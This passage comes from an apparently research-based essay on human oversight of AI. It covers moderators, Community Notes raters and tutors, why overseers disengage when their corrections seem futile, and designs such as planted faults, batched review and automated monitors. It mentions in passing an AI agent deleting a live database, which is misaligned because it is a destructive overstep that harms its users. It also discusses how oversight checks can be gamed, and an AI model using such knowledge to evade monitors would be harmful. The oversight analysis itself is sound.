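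Like the nurses who could not change an AI's score, this man saw what was wrong but could not act on it. His superiors gave him reason to think that doing nothing might help, but it did not help either.

More often, moderators don't find out the outcome of their work. *The Psychologist* notes that companies often don't tell them what happened after they escalated material to the authorities. Police who investigate online child exploitation do get feedback on their cases, which reminds them why the work matters.

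Amir (also a pseudonym), one of the TikTok workers, experienced both situations when he moved from ordinary moderation to a team that reports child safety violations and shares data with the police. He told Gebrekidan that he had sometimes seen people he helped, and that this gave him a sense of purpose that "gets lost when you're just tagging videos endlessly". He still found the work emotionally difficult, which suggests that distress and a sense of futility are separate problems.

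For *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators*, Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2023) interviewed 11 moderators who reviewed child sexual abuse material. The moderators described intrusive images, exhaustion and emotional shutdown, and one said that colleagues "transform into robots". A supervisor could easily mistake such numbness for resignation. Spence and colleagues did not identify futility as a theme, although some moderators said their tools kept them from doing the job effectively. The interviews concentrated on the effects of disturbing material, so the absence of that theme can't show that moderators felt their decisions mattered.

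One of those moderators said that more people quit teams that handled the worst material than teams that handled bullying or election misinformation. This suggests that they left because of trauma, since managers have no obvious reason to overrule decisions about child abuse more often than decisions about elections.

The two problems may still affect each other. *Content moderator mental health*, an online survey, found that the link between disturbing content and distress was weaker among moderators who got feedback about the importance of their role. But being told that the job is important is different from learning that a particular decision had an effect.

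Accounts of software reversing a moderator's decision are harder to find. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a supervisor told a moderator to make sure that none of the words the software had highlighted in yellow remained on a profile. This instruction left her no decision for the software to reverse, and the researchers watched her delete the words without considering the context.

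These accounts show that some moderators believe a decision achieved nothing, but they don't show whether anyone looked less carefully at the next video. Volunteers' records can help answer that question.

### How X chooses which notes to publish

Community Notes began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note to give readers context. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X attaches the note to the post only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

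To work this out, X fits a formula to all the ratings at once. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give its basic form:

rating = μ + h + i + f × g

μ is the average tendency of all raters to call notes helpful, and h is how generous this particular rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f and the note's slant is g, so f × g is positive when they lean the same way. The remaining term, i, is the note's general helpfulness. X publishes a note if i is at least 0.4 and the note is not too slanted.

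The table uses invented numbers for two notes with 100 raters each. It assumes that μ = 0.2, every rater is equally generous (h = 0), and each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. It ignores a correction that pulls the estimates towards zero.

| | Raters at +1 | Raters at −1 | Rated helpful overall | Slant (g) | Helpfulness (i) | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 say helpful | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.3 | No |
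| Note B | 40 of 50 say helpful | 40 of 50 | 80% | 0 | 0.6 | Yes |

The notes are equally popular, but the formula attributes much of note A's popularity to the number of raters who share its slant. An author who sees that 80 people approved of her note may reasonably wonder why nobody else can read it.

Most notes that volunteers write for X's Community Notes get no verdict, much as hospital staff who report an incident often hear nothing back. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), whose data now run to June 2026, found that 9.4% of notes had the status "helpful", about 3.5% were "not helpful", and the other 87.1% still needed more ratings.

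*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. Published notes took an average of 26 hours to appear, by which time they may achieve little. According to research cited by Alimohammadi and colleagues, a note attached within 12 hours cuts reposts by about half, while one attached after 48 hours cuts them by less than 10%.

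A helpful note can go unpublished. Truong and colleagues ran X's algorithm on simulated ratings, where they knew how helpful each note was. The algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished when every rater rated every note, but more than 40% when ratings were as sparse as they are on X.

### Do unpublished authors give up?

Volunteers are leaving sooner than they used to. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 46% of people who wrote their first note in the first half of 2023 were still writing a year later. The share fell to 40%, 34% and 31% for those who started in each of the next three half-years. Truong and colleagues report a similar decline in six-month retention, from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024. They also cite a finding that writers whose notes are never published are less likely to continue, and worry about what this means for the system's survival.

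That finding is what perceived futility would predict, but it would probably appear even if publication had no effect on anyone. Suppose every note has the same 9.4% chance. Someone who writes one note and leaves has a 9.4% chance of ever being published, whereas someone who writes 20 has a chance of

1 − 0.906²⁰ = 86%

Most people who leave early will have had no notes published, whatever their reason for leaving. People who wrote weak notes may also have cared less from the start.

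A fairer comparison is between writers whose notes barely passed the threshold and writers whose notes barely missed it. A few extra ratings could have changed the result for a note that scored 0.41 or 0.39, so the two groups should be similar in skill and commitment. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues made this comparison for the first notes of people who joined between January 2024 and June 2026.

Notes' scores change over time, but the researchers could calculate only the final ones, and some notes that ended below 0.4 had been public for a while. Fewer than half of notes with final scores between 0.35 and 0.38 had ever been public, compared with more than 90% of those between 0.40 and 0.42. The researchers adjusted for this and excluded notes within 0.01 of the 0.4 threshold, because X lets a published note's score fall to 0.39 before withdrawing it.

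Just below the threshold, about 69% of authors went on to write a second note. The researchers estimate that publication raised this share by 9.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.3 to 23.5, so the effect could be zero or large. As a check, they ran a simpler version of the test at the real threshold of 0.40 and at three false ones. The estimate was 5.0 points at 0.40, compared with −2.0 at 0.30, −1.9 at 0.35 and 3.2 at 0.45. The real threshold gave the largest jump, which is a faint sign of an effect, but none of the four estimates was statistically significant.

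Even the most generous reading can't explain much of the decline in retention. The share of notes published fell by 4.9 points between March 2024 and May 2025. If publication of a first note makes people 9.6 points more likely to write another, the fall should have reduced the share who do so by

0.049 × 9.6 = 0.47 points

At the top of the confidence interval, the reduction would be 1.15 points. One-year retention fell by nine points between people who joined in late 2023 and those who joined in late 2024. These figures measure different things, since writing a second note is easier than staying for a year, but the gap is large, perhaps because the most enthusiastic volunteers joined first.

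Failures could also discourage writers more as they accumulate. After one unpublished note, a writer has little reason to think that writing notes is futile, but she has more reason after ten. If each note has a 9.4% chance of being published, 37% of people who write ten will have had none published. But the rarity of success alone might discourage them, as it did the students in Teodorescu and Erev's key game. Nobody seems to have compared near misses and near hits among people who already have a string of failures.

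Because of an accident in May 2025, X briefly displayed no notes, so nothing contributors wrote could reach readers. The number of contributors dropped to 57% of its usual level. This looks like a large response to losing all effect on readers, but more than half carried on. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues point out that these people may not have noticed, or may not have cared.

Volunteers may not care whether the public reads their notes, because they may find writing them satisfying in itself. Earlier research suggests that many volunteers want to correct people they disagree with politically. Some notes argue that a post needs no note, and only other volunteers ever see those.

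People can also act while believing that acting is futile. PEN America's *Shouting into the Void* quotes the writer Jaclyn Friedman, who said that reporting abuse to social media companies felt like "shouting into a void", but that she kept doing it because not reporting would be even worse. Like Colleen Taylor when she objected to Robodebt, Friedman didn't need to expect success to keep reporting.

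### Raters who follow the majority

Like the paid moderators in India, volunteers who rate notes on X do well by agreeing with whoever decides, a pressure that has little to do with futility. In September 2022 X began scoring volunteers by whether their ratings matched a note's final status. New volunteers must reach a minimum score before they can write notes.

Alimohammadi and colleagues model the result as a compromise. A rater reports

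ρ × her own view + (1 − ρ) × the verdict she expects

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and falls as the topic gets more controversial. If she thinks a note is helpful (1), expects X to reject it (0), and gives both equal weight, she reports 0.5, or "somewhat helpful".

They then looked for signs of this in the data. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between how well a note fit a rater's politics and how she rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of raters who held the minority viewpoint fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

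The first result, the fall in correlation, would also occur if raters had begun to judge notes on their merits instead of by political side, which would be an improvement. The move away from controversial notes is harder to explain that way. However, Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, X then opened the programme to many more people, and it relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time. Any of these changes could have affected who rated what. Alimohammadi and colleagues call their comparison of topics descriptive.

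If they are right, conformity would be harder to detect than giving up. A rater who gives up leaves a gap in the data, but one who conforms rates as many notes as before and agrees with the outcome more often, so she looks diligent and accurate. She may also be quite sure that her ratings count, since X uses them to judge her, so promising her that they make a difference would not help.

A rater who conforms can make someone else's work futile. A note on a controversial post needs support from both sides, so if minority raters avoid such notes, it may never get the ratings it needs.

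Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by consistency instead. Their method fits X's formula, measures how far each person's ratings are from what the formula predicts for someone with the same viewpoint, and gives more weight to people whose ratings are closer, so a consistent dissenter would keep her influence. On data from July 2023 to June 2024, the method reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28%, but the mean error by only 6%.

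### Human posts and AI notes

Moderators judge what people write, which limits how much their experience reveals about overseeing AI. Paid moderation is the most similar, because people check a fast stream of mostly harmless items, often after software has flagged them. Their decisions also help train that software, according to Gebrekidan, so they are correcting an AI system, though they may not think of it that way.

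An important difference between moderating content and supervising a coding agent is that people disagree about what counts as a moderation error. Barnoy compared decisions by professional moderators, an AI system and 863 registered users on the same uncivil comments. The users would have published about two-thirds of them, and their choices were closer to the AI's than to the professionals'. When an assessor reverses a moderator's decision, the two may therefore just have different standards. There is no such disagreement when a programmer's agent deletes a live database. Moderators also have to look at images of abuse, which programmers don't, so burnout and turnover among moderators are a poor guide to how long programmers will keep supervising agents.

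The volunteers' records are better evidence about persistence, but a discouraged employee can't just close the app and is more likely to stay and keep clicking.

On X, the distinction between moderating people and overseeing AI has started to disappear. In 2025 the company announced that AI systems could write notes too. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that a handful of these systems now write most of the notes rated helpful, while the number of published notes written by people is far below its peak. Volunteers who rate the AI-written notes are overseeing AI, since their ratings help decide whether the public sees those notes.

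Retention was falling before the AI writers arrived, so it is unclear whether they are driving people away or doing work that people had already stopped doing. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues also cite a study by Zhou and Hou, which found that people engaged less with Community Notes after X introduced its chatbot Grok, perhaps because users could ask Grok to check a claim instead.

Some note writers may also have stopped because an AI usually gets there first. Such a writer could be right that her notes make little or no difference, even if X would publish every one of them, because readers would have seen a correction anyway. In this case, though, she still gets the outcome she wanted.

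## Designs for the overseer's daily work

The people who design an overseer's job largely determine how much her corrections achieve and how much of the result she sees.

Mitchell and colleagues, who described how careless approvals might shape an agent's training, also list ways to help people oversee agents, though they ran no trials of their own. The table shows nine of their proposals and which term of the inspection model each mainly changes: the share of faulty outputs (q), the chance that an inspection finds a fault (d) or the time an inspection takes (c).

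| Proposal | Mainly changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record a view before seeing the AI's | d | Trial with physicians, no overall benefit |
| Review a whole batch of work at once | c | Related work only |
| Let software check routine matters | q and c | Comparison with 1,053 testers; one live system |
| Plant known faults | d, and the overseer's estimate of q | Use in airports; related laboratory trials |
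| Do the task without AI at intervals | d | Flight simulator experiment |
| Enforce breaks | d | Experiments on long watches |
| Rotate people between tasks | d | Related work only |
| Track whether reviewers ask for more information when stakes rise | d | New proposal, no trial |
| Track whether an agent's style changes as its user tires | d | New proposal, no trial |

None of the nine proposals changes e, the efficacy of intervention. The full list has six goals: to prevent automation bias, fatigue, overreliance and cognitive overload, and to support judgement and engagement. None of these is to make sure that an intervention takes effect. Action gating comes closest, because it makes an agent wait for someone to verify a consequential step before taking it. An organisation could adopt most of the list and still discard its overseers' corrections. Gaube and colleagues do include efficacy,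 writing that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how able the overseer is to identify them, and how well the available interventions work.

### Showing overseers what they changed

The obvious remedy for perceived futility is to show overseers what happened after they intervened. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, tried this with eight tutors on a university statistics course, where an AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises. Each week every tutor reviewed at least five of the assistant's conversations and commented on how it should have behaved. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before they affected any students, so for two months the comments had no effect on the assistant.

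After six weeks, when their comments were having no effect, seven of the eight tutors said they did not know whether the comments had any.

In week nine, the researchers turned the recurring comments into new instructions for the assistant, mainly to keep its explanations short and give away less in its hints. They also added five features to the tutors' screen, including a filter for choosing conversations, a page for sharing them with other tutors, and an inbox for comments on their own feedback. Ratings of mastery, which covers how well people understand their role and how they are doing in it, then rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. But in the final workshop, all eight still raised doubts about their impact.

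The study had no comparison group and changed everything at once, so it can't show what raised the ratings. The inbox alone could have made tutors feel more competent without giving them any more influence. Tutors also used the new screen for only about three weeks and saw a single change to the assistant. Faas and colleagues expect more frequent changes to help. They conclude that the missing sense of impact is "not an interface problem but an oversight problem" when overseers can't follow an intervention through to its effect.

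One of the new features let tutors write directly to a student whose conversation had gone wrong. One tutor said this gave them "more authority to judge" where the assistant was right or wrong. A message could help that student immediately, whereas a comment on the assistant could at best help later students. But students could not reply, so tutors still didn't find out whether their messages had helped.

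The study also found that efficacy was low partly because the tutors had no agreed standard for how the assistant should behave, a problem separate from ignored reports. One tutor realised that they had objected to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another. If tutors request fuller hints in half their comments and shorter ones in the other half, no revision can satisfy more than half of the comments, however quickly the developers act. Someone has to decide how the assistant should behave before corrections can steadily improve it.

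Other work aims to make corrections last. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) proposes retraining a system on records of past interventions and letting users describe how it should adapt to the situations that made them step in. According to *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025), the developers of a tool that ranks unusual public health data went further, requiring changes to the ranking method to come directly from their interactions with reviewers and engineers. With a rule like this, developers can tell a reviewer which change she prompted.

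An overseer who is told "Correction accepted" learns only that her correction arrived. It would be more useful to tell her that the record still held her value a week later, that the model no longer makes the error, or that the developers decided against a change and why. Even then, some of those records might have been fixed without her. To show her whether her corrections made a difference, the organisation would also need to report what happened to similar faults that nobody corrected.

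This takes work because somebody has to trace each correction. It also changes only what the overseer believes, so the clerk whose corrections vanish overnight would learn to stop making them.

Feedback on accuracy works differently because it can raise an overseer's estimate of q, which is separate from whether corrections work. The programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed more hidden defects after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. One explained that an unexpected failure had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions".

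### Fewer and larger decisions

Before the study with tutors, Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which 12 people with grading experience oversaw an AI that marked student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check its marks on 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Most started by regrading every answer, then realised they could not finish. Some felt useless or bored. One participant instead looked for students who might fail because of an AI error, and enjoyed the task more than the others did. In the model, these are the cases with a high B, the harm that an intervention averts.

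The four groups then designed their own screens. Two deliberately left out accept or reject decisions for individual tests and used a single button to finish the whole task. One participant wanted to start with the AI's least certain answers, "where they need me most".

Mitchell and colleagues recommend something similar for agents, which could complete a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together. This makes it easier to judge related actions, and it makes each decision more likely to matter. Suppose that 2% of actions are faulty and that an agent presents them ten at a time. The share of batches with at least one fault is

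1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

A reviewer who should object to almost one batch in five has more reason to stay alert than one who should object to one action in 50. Claude Code users reject plans and refuse permission prompts at different rates, which fits this idea but also has other explanations.

Reviewing conversations in batches could particularly help with the feeling of futility. Several tutors suggested grouping similar conversations so that they could comment once on the whole group. Forty identical corrections would then become one request, whose outcome would be much easier to track.

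A batch of actions takes longer to inspect than a single action, and the overseer can miss a fault in it, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found when their display listed an agent's steps at length. Rejecting a batch may also throw away nine good actions along with the bad one, so intervening wastes more work. And if the agent has already deleted a live database, reviewing the deletion is too late. Batches therefore suit work that someone can undo, but the agent should still have to stop and wait before doing anything irreversible.

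### Planted faults

X-ray machines at many airports sometimes add a stored image of a threat, such as a weapon, to the picture of a passenger's bag, a technology called threat image projection. According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, a screener who doesn't react to a planted image within a set time sees a message that she missed it. She also gets a message when she finds one or raises the alarm over a bag without one.

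Real threats are so rare that, without planted images, screeners would get little practice and almost no feedback. Planted images also counteract people's tendency to miss targets that seldom appear. The best evidence that this works is still the laboratory research by Wolfe and colleagues, in which short periods when targets were common reduced misses but raised false alarms. An overseer of AI who becomes more willing to reject outputs will likewise reject more good ones.

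Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues note that many airports use planted images to measure screeners' performance. An organisation could do the same with overseers of AI, but it would need a lot of planted faults to judge any one person. If someone catches 14 out of 20, her rate is 70%, with a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) = 0.20

so her true rate could easily be 50% or 90%. Hofer and Schwaninger likewise recommend using aggregated data to assess individuals.

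Planting faults can keep an overseer looking by reminding her that faults exist, giving her practice, or letting her employer notice when she stops. But catching a planted fault prevents no harm, so planting them doesn't make it more worthwhile to look for real ones. Knowing that her employer will notice may motivate her even if she thinks intervening is futile, but it gives her a reason to find only the planted faults. If she learns to tell them from real ones, she can score well while real faults go through.

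Mitchell and colleagues warn that people tend to game any measure that becomes a target. They also point out that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could later use the data to evaluate performance. They suggest responding to a missed fault with a break, a change of task or retraining. That seems sensible, because a reprimand would add fear to whatever caused the miss.

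An organisation could also use planted faults to measure efficacy. It knows the right answer for each one, so it can check whether the overseer's correction is still in place a week later. If she catches 16 of 20 but only six corrections last, the lost corrections are a bigger problem than her attention. The planted faults would have to go through the same import and supervisors as real cases, and someone would have to remove any that remained before they did damage.

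### Taking the task back

Another way to keep overseers capable of intervening is to have them occasionally do the work themselves. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulator over three 30-minute sessions. Participants managed fuel and did a tracking task by hand while watching for failures in an automated system that handled engine status.

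All the groups were poor at detecting the automation's failures during their first 40 minutes with it. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard took over. For the comparison groups, the engines stayed automated throughout. After the automation resumed, both groups with a manual period detected significantly more failures.

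The manual period may have taught people what a healthy engine looks like, which would raise d. It may also have relieved the monotony or reminded them that engines go wrong. The experiment was not designed to separate these explanations, or to test whether anyone felt that reporting failures was pointless. The research on rats suggests that directly controlling an outcome may also have protected people against later passivity, but ten minutes of practice can help a person without any such protective effect.

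*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites this experiment and six others as evidence that moving work between people and machines can improve performance, reduce workload or preserve skills. It also warns that too little work can be as dangerous as too much, because people's attention slips.

The main drawback is that the organisation gives up some of the automation it paid for. Ten minutes out of 90 would add up to about one working day in nine for a clerk. Manual work also doesn't stop the system from reversing her decisions. If the overnight import overwrites the records she corrects, it will presumably overwrite the ones she fills in herself.

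### Breaks and rotation

Breaks are the simplest remedy for fatigue, and they helped the observers in Mackworth's clock test. Mitchell and colleagues recommend making breaks compulsory, moving people between tasks, and sharing long or high-stakes jobs among several overseers. They cite US limits on flight crews' duty hours as a precedent for shifts.

Most of the decline in a typical vigilance experiment happens within the first half-hour, so a lunch break after four hours comes much too late to prevent it. An organisation that needs constant monitoring and limits each turn to 30 minutes needs two people who alternate, which is affordable only if each has other useful work to do in between.

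Neither measure makes interventions more effective. An overseer who returns from a break to find the same corrections gone has as much reason to give up as before. If perceived futility is the problem, breaks should help little. A manager could therefore use them as a rough diagnosis, since attention that recovers after each break suggests fatigue.

Rotation can even hide the fact that corrections are not getting through to the developers. Suppose the same error appears 40 times in a month. A reviewer who handled every case would notice that her corrections were having no effect. If eight people share the work, each sees the error about five times and may put it down to bad luck. They will probably stay motivated for longer because they are slower to discover that their corrections don't last. The organisation will also take longer to hear about the problem, unless the reviewers keep a shared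 record of their corrections.

### Controls that only appear to work

A placebo control is a setting or button that has no effect on what it appears to control. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues, 2018) studied such settings on a social media feed. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't do what they expected, they often blamed themselves, even when the settings worked at random.

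The experiments with an illusory choice of task and with a circle that flashed at a key press both suggest that someone who believes her action caused a result has a reason to act again, and that a placebo can create that belief as well as a real control can. A manager might therefore be tempted to add a "report this error" button that does nothing. It would be cheaper than employing engineers to read the reports, and overseers might well stay more engaged.

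A placebo form would leave the errors in place. It could even be worse than admitting that nobody reads the reports, because an overseer who knew that could try another route, such as telephoning the developers. Self-blame adds to the problem. A reviewer who thinks she must have filled in the form badly has what Abramson and colleagues call personal helplessness, and may ask for training when she needs a working form.

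Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. The illusion can deceive managers and customers as well as the overseer, and they may accept a risky system because they think a person can stop it.

Overseers may eventually find out that a button is fake. They would then probably trust the organisation less, as team members did when a leader asked for their input and disregarded it. They would also have reason to doubt the real buttons, and may ignore a control that works, such as an emergency stop, because it looks much like the fake one.

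It can be hard to tell whether a design restores influence or only the feeling of it. A progress bar, for example, can be accurate or misleading, depending on what moves it. One way to test a design is to run planted faults through the system, apply the overseers' corrections to a random half of them, and discard the corrections to the rest. If the two halves end up the same, the control is a placebo, even if it makes overseers believe they have influence. A message that reveals a real but delayed effect passes this test and corrects the false belief that intervening is useless.

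### Leaving routine checks to software

If people are poor at reviewing hundreds of routine actions, an organisation could give that job to software and keep people for rare, consequential decisions. The best-known evidence for this is Anthropic's comparison, in which a classifier blocked most of the dangerous commands, while the testers approved most of them.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a live system of AI agents that divided the work in this way. An earlier study of 22 incidents in the system found that people noticed about 70% of them by looking at the output as a user would. Tests and automatic checks caught almost none of the failures that produced plausible-looking results. These failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. An automated observer now checks daily for every known pattern of such failures, within 24 hours of the agents producing the work.

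The observer detected none of the four incidents held back to test it on new problems. Four is a small number, but the result is unsurprising for software that looks for known patterns. People therefore still have to find new problems.

This arrangement helps address the sense of futility because a person can report a problem once and have the software check for it every day, instead of making the same correction 40 times. Once someone adds the new pattern to the observer's list, the report has a lasting effect even if the developers never fix the underlying fault.

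One objection is that people who no longer do routine checks lose practice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing automation weakens the skills people need to oversee it, so they are least prepared when something unusual happens. In Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, participants in a simulated air traffic control task had to step in when automation failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft. Those who had worked with less automation resolved these conflicts faster.

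Another objection is that faults become rarer for the human reviewer, and people miss more of what they rarely see. How serious this is depends on which outputs she reviews. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 outputs are faulty and that the software flags 50 outputs, including 18 of the faulty ones. If she reviews the flagged outputs, 36% of them are faulty, so she should have little trouble staying alert. Only two of the 950 outputs that the software passed are faulty, or about 0.2%, and almost nobody could stay alert for long while reviewing those.

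An overseer should probably review what the software flags, plus a small random sample of what it passes. The sample would give her practice with ordinary cases and show how often the software misses something. Planting faults in the sample would ensure there is something for her to find. An organisation could add periods of fully manual work if her skills still declined.

The software also has to refer cases early enough for a person to make a difference. The customer service workers at Alibaba put less effort into chats that the algorithm passed on only after the customer had become frustrated. An overseer who receives only cases she can no longer fix could reasonably conclude that intervening is futile, even though every decision she gets is important.

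### Higher efficacy or quicker inspection

Many of these designs make checking easier, but few make corrections work more often. The inspection model illustrates how much this matters. Three designs could be tried with the overseer who stopped inspecting because only 40% of her interventions worked. Each inspection took her 3 minutes and was worth 2.88 minutes. The first design raises the share of interventions that work to 70%, and she comes to believe it. The second halves the time an inspection takes. The third is a placebo that convinces her 70% of her interventions work when the true figure is still 40%.

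The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are faulty. If the overseer inspects every output, she finds 16 of the faulty ones. Each attempt at correction takes 20 minutes, and each successful correction saves 500 minutes.

| Design | Does she inspect? | Faults corrected | Net minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No | 0 | 0 |
| Efficacy rises to 70% | Yes | 11.2 | 2,280 |
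| Inspection takes 1.5 minutes | Yes | 6.4 | 1,380 |
| Placebo | Yes | 6.4 | −120 |
| Higher efficacy and quicker inspection | Yes | 11.2 | 3,780 |

For example, higher efficacy saves 11.2 × 500 = 5,600 minutes. The attempts take 16 × 20 = 320 minutes and the inspections take 3,000, so the net saving is 2,280 minutes.

Making inspections quicker gets the overseer checking again, but most of the faults she finds still go uncorrected. To save as much time overall as the design that makes her corrections more effective, this design would have to cut each inspection to 36 seconds, and even then 9.6 of the 16 faults she found would remain. With the placebo, she works as hard as she would if her corrections were effective, but she spends more time than she saves.

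As the AI gets better, the overseer also needs both real improvements for inspection to be worthwhile. If only 1% of outputs are faulty, higher efficacy alone makes an inspection worth 2.64 minutes, but it takes 3. Quicker inspection alone cuts the time to 1.5 minutes, but the inspection is worth only 1.44. With both, an inspection takes 1.5 minutes and is worth 2.64, so she keeps inspecting.

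## Authority, incentives and law

Whether an intervention works depends largely on what other people have agreed to do about it. A better screen can show an overseer what happened to her correction, but it can't stop an overnight import from overwriting it or make a physician read her notes.

Four arrangements outside the software affect whether an overseer checks the system and intervenes. A right to stop the system lets her decision take effect without anyone else's consent, which raises the efficacy of intervention (e in the earlier model). Protection from reprisals lowers the burden of intervening (a). Paid time for checking shifts the burden of inspecting (c) to her employer, so she doesn't have to fit it around her other targets. A duty to answer requires a named person to act on her objection or explain why not.

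Any one of these may achieve little without the others. Content moderators can usually take down a post on their own authority, but they may have only 20 seconds to decide. Colleen Taylor found the time to write down what was wrong with Robodebt, but nobody gave her a proper answer.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

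| Condition | What it means | How an overseer can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change what the system does or what follows from it | An import overwrites her corrections |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the system, the situation and the effects of intervening | A long list of steps hides the fault |
| Self-control | She can act on her own decisions and keep her attention on the task | She has watched for hours without a break |
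| Fitting intentions | She wants to do what the role requires | A target rewards her for approving |

When interventions really are futile, the overseer lacks causal power, and she cannot gain it through effort or training. The belief that they are futile harms oversight by changing her intentions, since a person who thinks her effort is wasted may well become unwilling to make it. Sterz and colleagues point out that someone who is unwilling to make the effort to reduce a risk is not an effective overseer, even if she meets the other three conditions. If her belief is wrong, the problem began with epistemic access, because she didn't know what her interventions achieved.

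The EDPS's 2025 briefing builds on these conditions but replaces self-control with agency, meaning that the operator must be able to override the system when appropriate. This usefully separates being technically able to override a system from being allowed to. Staff in the Polish job centres had the technical ability, but some local managers banned overrides.

Overseers with the authority to override an AI may still use it to serve their employer rather than to make decisions fairer. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from an AI that corrected for bias, and others saw recommendations from one that did not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests first.

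### Paying people to check a reliable system

Overseers may fail to check an AI's work even when their employer gives them all the authority they need. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, studied how to pay people to keep checking. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's journal, they found that the more reliable an AI becomes, the more it costs to motivate anyone to oversee it, a result they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

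*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) establishes a more general version of the result. In its model, a worker can submit the AI's output without looking, or spend effort checking it, which gives her some chance of catching any error. She earns a bonus if the final output is right, whether or not she checked it. A worker who never checks still collects most of the bonuses, and she collects more as the AI improves. To get her to check, the employer has to offer a bonus so large that even a tiny increase in her chance of earning it is worth the effort.

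Take an overseer who needs 3 minutes to inspect an output and catches 80% of faults. Measure her bonus in minutes of wages, and ignore the time it takes to fix a fault. If 2% of outputs are faulty, an unchecked output is right 98% of the time and a checked one 99.6% of the time. Checking raises her chance of a bonus by 0.016, so it pays her only if

bonus × 0.016 > 3, or bonus > 187.5

To get three minutes of checking, the employer would have to pay more than three hours' wages for every correct output. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates, again assuming that a missed fault wastes 500 minutes.

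| Faulty outputs | Bonus needed | Average bonus paid per output | Average loss that checking prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.75 | 18 | 80 |
| 10% | 37.5 | 36.75 | 40 |
| 2% | 187.5 | 186.75 | 8 |
| 1% | 375 | 374.25 | 4 |

In every row, 3 minutes of checking prevents a loss of more than 3 minutes, so the checking is worth doing. But at error rates of 1% and 2%, the employer would pay far more in bonuses than it saved. With these numbers, checking is worthwhile when more than 0.75% of outputs are faulty, but paying this kind of bonus for it is worthwhile only when more than about 9.6% are.

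Futility increases the bonus an overseer needs to make checking worthwhile. At a 2% error rate, if only 40% of her corrections last, checking raises the chance of a correct final output by 0.64 percentage points, and the bonus needed rises from 187.5 minutes to about 469.

The calculation assumes that the employer can't see whether the overseer looked and can't fine her. Docking three hours' wages for every faulty output would create the same incentive much more cheaply, but a careful overseer still misses one fault in five and would be fined for it. The calculation also assumes that she cares only about money and effort, whereas a nurse who checks a score to protect her patient may need no bonus.

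Related models suggest that people's effort may drop suddenly as an AI improves. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), this happens once the AI's reliability passes a threshold, and productivity falls too. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), workers decide how hard to try based partly on how capable they think the AI is, which they may misjudge.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, a rational employer may respond to the paradox by delaying the better AI, letting it work alone and accepting occasional failures, or even choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. A more attractive solution is an AI with predictable weaknesses. Suppose all 20 faults in 1,000 outputs fall within a group of 100 that people can recognise in advance. In that group, 20% of outputs are faulty, so the bonus needed is only 18.75 minutes. Bonuses for checking the group total about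 1,800 minutes, and the checks prevent 8,000 minutes of losses. If the 20 faults could be anywhere, the bonuses would total 186,750 minutes.

Planted faults offer another way out, because the employer knows where they are and can pay for each one the overseer catches. If 5% of outputs contain a planted fault, a bonus of 75 minutes per catch makes an inspection worth

0.05 × 0.8 × 75 = 3 minutes

however rare the real faults are. The employer then pays about 3 minutes per output, which is what the work takes. But this bonus doesn't depend on the efficacy of intervention either. It could keep someone checking diligently for years while an import wiped out every correction she made.

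### What the law asks

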